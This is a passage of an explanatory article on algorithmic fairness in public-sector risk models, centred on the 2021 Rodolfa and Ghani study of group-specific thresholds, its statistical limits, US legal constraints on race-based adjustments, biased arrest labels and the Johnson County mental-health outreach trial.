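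Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no direct rebuttal, formal reply or independent replication of the 2021 study, although its code and the DonorsChoose outputs are public. Recent work on whether fairness reduces accuracy suggests that the answer depends on the setting and on how much fairness an agency demands. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), accuracy on four standard datasets stays fairly stable while the weight on fairness is small or moderate, then drops visibly as the weight increases. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) reports that whether a trade-off exists, and what shape it takes, depends heavily on how researchers define fairness and the benefit of a decision. It recommends examining the available trade-offs before imposing a constraint.

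Rodolfa and colleagues also limit their finding to one measure of fairness and one attribute at a time, and say that balancing several measures at once needs further study. To be fair across race and sex together, an agency could set a threshold for each combination, but three racial groups and two sexes make six groups, some perhaps too small for stable recall. The team argues that its setting is still common, because choosing a limited number of people or cases to help was the most common type of problem in its more than 100 projects with governments and charities.

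### What the significance tests can show

The 2021 paper had only five to ten test periods in each setting, so its significance tests could have missed a nontrivial loss of precision. Suppose the difference in precision between adjusted and unadjusted models varies from period to period with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Over five periods, as in El Salvador, the average loss would have to exceed about 2.5 points to be significant at the 5% level, even in a test that compares the two models period by period. Over ten periods, it would have to exceed about 1.4 points.

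The test periods also overlap, because the Johnson County data cover little more than six years and each of the ten tests needs 12 months of outcomes. The nine San Jose tests overlap too. Neighbouring tests share many of the same jail bookings or violations, so together they provide less information than the same number of independent tests would.

To show that two models are equally precise, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss counts as negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. A high p-value can't replace this check, since very noisy data would also produce one. The claim that the loss was negligible therefore depends on how small the measured differences were, not on the p-values.

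## Costs that precision does not measure

A programme can keep the same precision at top k while it takes help away from some people in need, breaks the law or selects people it cannot help. Group-specific thresholds are open to objections of all three kinds, and Ghani's team has answered some of them in print.

### People who lose their places

When k is fixed, every place an agency gives to one group comes from another. Rodolfa and colleagues describe the adjustment as trading true positives (selected people who are in need) in one group for true positives in another. In the invented programme with 100 places, precision stayed at 75%, but ten people in need in group A lost help so that ten in group B could get it.

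Those who lose out may also object that the programme treats similar people differently. Suppose the cut-off is 0.65 in group A and 0.55 in group B. A person who scores 0.6 then gets help in group B but not in group A. If the scores are calibrated, two people with that score are equally likely to be in need, and they are treated differently only because of their group. Rodolfa and colleagues attribute this objection to Corbett-Davies and his co-authors.

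They reply in the Los Angeles paper that the usual alternative does the same thing less visibly. Suppose an agency avoids separate cut-offs by choosing a fairer but less predictive model. Someone whom the more predictive model would have selected loses a place. The agency had data showing that person's higher risk and ignored it for the sake of fairness.

This is a good reply to people who would give up some accuracy for fairness but dislike separate cut-offs, though not to those who would rank everybody by risk and accept the disparity. For the second group, Rodolfa's team cites Moritz Hardt and his co-authors' argument that adjusting a model's output moves the burden of its uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. But when k is fixed, much of that burden falls on people in need in the other group. The agency can take it on only by paying for more places, as in the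 larger programmes that the team offered Los Angeles.

### Whether thresholds set by race are lawful

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The court held that this was racial discrimination under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. According to Rodolfa and colleagues, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors suggested in 2016 that the ruling might prohibit any adjustment by race after an algorithm has produced its results. Setting a different threshold for each racial group is such an adjustment.

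Rodolfa's team also cites Jason Bent, Pauline Kim and Mark MacCarthy, who read the case more narrowly. They say New Haven erred by taking back a benefit it had already awarded, so an agency may still audit an algorithm and improve it for future decisions. The team's procedure would pass this test because it sets each group's number of places before the programme selects anyone. The team cites the law professor Aziz Huq, who argues that an algorithm's long-term effect on racial disparities should decide whether it is acceptable. The 2021 paper leaves the legal implications to future work.

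All these articles predate the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. Under that decision, a government's use of race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard called strict scrutiny. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies the same standard to private bodies that take federal money.

Federal policy then moved further against adjustments by race. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, under which an organisation can break the law through a neutral rule that has unequal effects, even if it intended no discrimination. It also tells them to review state laws that impose such liability. The order doesn't mention algorithms or prohibit separate thresholds, and it can't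 repeal a statute. But it weakens one legal reason to adjust a model, the risk of federal action over unequal results.

The Department of Justice (2025) went further in a rule that took effect on 10 December 2025. The rule removes from the department's Title VI regulations a ban on methods that have a discriminatory effect, and a passage that allowed, and sometimes required, funding recipients to take affirmative action. The department argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to treat racial groups differently to even out results, which it says the Constitution forbids. Thresholds set by race closely fit that description, but this is the department's reading of the law, not a court's ruling on an algorithm.

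An agency can still check whether recall differs by race, even if it cannot correct the difference with separate cut-offs. Under the department's regulations, recipients should still have racial data on who benefits from their programmes, and under the rule, unequal outcomes can help to prove intentional discrimination.

The 2021 study defined groups by race only in Johnson County. It used neighbourhood income in San Jose and school poverty on DonorsChoose, and Title VI covers neither, only race, colour and national origin. American law does not apply in El Salvador. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, suggest that policymakers who may not use race could use geography or socioeconomic status instead.

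Using income as a substitute for race may not be legally safe if the purpose is racial. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance on discrimination by recipients of federal funds. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the guidance treats neutral criteria as unlawful if an organisation adopts them to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. It also covers state and local governments that receive federal money, but its suggested best practices are not binding, according to *Attorney General Memo to Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Foley. A city that balances inspections by income to protect poorer tenants therefore has a stronger case than a county that uses income as a stand-in for race. Equal recall by income also might not produce equal recall by race, since the 2021 study did not test whether it does.

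### Biased records

A jail booking depends on what the police do as well as what a person does. Many minor offences lead to no arrest, and police enforce the law more heavily in some communities than in others. Rodolfa and colleagues call later arrests and bookings "highly imperfect proxies" for crime. If bookings miss more of the need in one group than in another, a model with equal recall on bookings will not have equal recall on need.

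Suppose two groups of equal size each contain 100 people who need mental health outreach, and the police book 80 of those people in the first group and 40 in the second. A programme with 25% recall on bookings in both groups reaches 20 booked people in the first group and 10 in the second. If nobody else on its list needs outreach, the programme reaches 20% of those in need in the first group and 10% in the second, although the measured recall disparity is 1. Group-specific thresholds can't correct this, because the agency sets them from the same booking records.

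The team's own replies come from its Los Angeles project, and they are convincing for that project. The team argues that because the programme offered help, a biased prediction of high risk did less harm than it would in sentencing. It also argues that a return to the justice system was the right outcome to predict, even if policing was unfair, because someone the police never arrested again would have no use for a plan.

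The team also presented recall proportional to prevalence as a way to counteract base-rate differences that biased records might have produced. This works if heavy policing has harmed a group and the programme can make up for some of the harm. But it makes the problem worse if the records undercount a group's need. In the example above, the first group would have twice the recall of the second on bookings and four times the recall on need.

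The Los Angeles reply is weaker in Johnson County, where outreach comes before any new booking and is meant to meet mental health needs. Rodolfa and colleagues had no direct measure of those needs, so they used visits to the county's mental health centre as a substitute. Their label also included bookings on bench warrants, which courts generally issue when someone misses a court date. Some people miss court because they have no transport, so a booking may be a poor indicator of their mental health. The label is still relevant because reducing bookings was itself one of the county's goals.

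San Jose has a different problem. Its inspectors visit riskier properties more often and more thoroughly, so violations are probably more likely to be found in buildings the city already considers risky. The labels in El Salvador and on DonorsChoose are closer to the outcome of interest, because they record whether a student returned to school or a request received its money. Rodolfa and colleagues list choosing labels carefully among the simple ways to reduce bias, but they measure recall only against the recorded labels.

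### When correct selection does not bring benefit

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that agencies should judge a policy by its consequences, not by whether its predictions satisfy a rule such as equal error rates. Their main example is a programme of free rides to court. The people most likely to miss a court date are not necessarily the ones who would attend if given a ride. A court date can also matter much more to one person than to another, which a yes-or-no label does not record.

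If help works better in one group than in another, an adjustment can change how many people a programme helps without changing its precision. Suppose that in the invented programme with 100 places, help works for half of the people in need in group A and a fifth of those in group B. A single threshold reaches 60 people in need in A and 15 in B, and the help works for 33 of them. Group-specific thresholds reach 50 and 25, and the help works for 30. Precision is 75% in both cases. If the success rates were swapped, the adjustment would help three more people instead of three fewer.

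In the method that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose, an agency first states how much it values different outcomes. A policy's score is the average value of its outcomes minus a penalty for unequal spending:

score = average value of outcomes − λ × (sum of the groups' spending gaps)

A group's spending gap is the difference between spending per person in that group and overall. The agency chooses λ, the weight on equality, and a computer finds the highest-scoring policy within the budget.

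They illustrate the need for such a choice with 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. With a budget of $80,000, the policy that produced the most court appearances per dollar would spend $7.40 on rides per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse and their rides cost more. The programme was hypothetical, and the calculation assumed that everyone who received a ride would appear in court.

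The team also asked 136 Americans how they would divide rides if Black residents lived farther from the courthouse than white residents. Most would give up some court appearances to provide more rides to Black clients, but they differed widely on how many, so no single rule, including equal recall, would satisfy all of them. In a simulated population, equalizing false negative rates did not produce the policy that a hypothetical official preferred, even though the team counted only people whom a ride would get to court, a measure closer to benefit than Ghani's. A different official, with a different λ, would have preferred the equal-rates policy.

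Ghani's team largely accepts this objection. In the Los Angeles paper, Rodolfa and colleagues write that fair decisions are "far from sufficient" for fair outcomes. They advise programmes to test whether help works differently across groups, and to use the results to decide whom to help and how to redesign the help. But a new programme has no record of who responds to it. *Learning to Be Fair* proposes adaptive experiments, which use results as they come in to direct more help to the people who seem to benefit. An agency without such evidence may have to start by predicting risk.

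### The Johnson County trial

Johnson County's field trial tested whether outreach works and whether it works best for the people at highest risk. Rodolfa and colleagues report on people who entered the trial up to January 2020 and were randomly assigned to receive outreach or join the control group. Of the 100 people on each month's outreach list, 40 came from the top fifth of risk scores, 40 from the middle fifth and 20 from the bottom two-fifths. Everyone in the control group could still use the county's existing services.

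The table gives the results for the highest-risk tier over the following year.

| Outcome | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county mental health centre | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Entered one of the centre's programmes | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
| Needed an ambulance | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
| Arrested in the county's two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
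| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

Outreach clearly led more people to use the mental health centre. Its effect on jail bookings, the outcome the model predicts, is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 5. The paper gives the size of this tier as 1,009 people in its text and 508 in a table, and the standard error for bookings fits the smaller number. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. Monthly jail bookings fell by about 40%, and the crisis team sent letters instead of knocking on doors.

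The trial's largest and most consistent effects were in the highest-risk tier. In the other two tiers, the effects on arrests, bookings and days in jail were small and inconsistent. These results partly address the objection that the people at highest risk may not be the ones who benefit from help, which the team had suspected before the trial.

The paper does not report the effects of outreach separately by race, so it can't show whether equal recall would benefit white and non-white people equally, or whether moving outreach places from one group to the other would change the number of bookings the county prevents. Dividing a tier of 508 people by race would have made the estimates even less certain.

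A study of another outreach programme in the county gives some reason to expect differences. In *Reducing Re-Arrests Through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach*, Batistich, Evans and Phillips examined people identified by jail screening as having a severe mental illness. After the programme began, the share booked again within 60 days of release fell by 7.8 percentage points more among county residents than among non-residents. The effect on reoffending was larger for people who reported symptoms but had never received mental healthcare. Black and Hispanic Americans face greater barriers to such care, so outreach might help them more on average, though neither study tested this. If it does, equal recall in Johnson County would bring benefits that precision does not measure.

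Staff can also change who gets help. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that fairness depends on how people act on a model's predictions. If caseworkers can skip names, they can undo the balance the thresholds created. In the field trial, the crisis team did not know anyone's risk tier or rank, but some people had moved or refused contact. The programme that Batistich and colleagues studied tried to contact 95% of eligible people and reached 45%. If a county has better phone numbers for one group, recall that is equal on its list will be unequal among the people it reaches.

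An agency would also find it hard to check fairness once a preventive programme is running. If outreach keeps someone out of jail, that person will appear in the records as a wrong prediction, so a successful programme lowers the measured precision. Los Angeles would avoid this problem because its plans take effect only after a person returns. For other programmes, Rodolfa and colleagues suggest methods from programme evaluation. One such method is a control group like Johnson County's, which shows how many people would have returned to jail without help.
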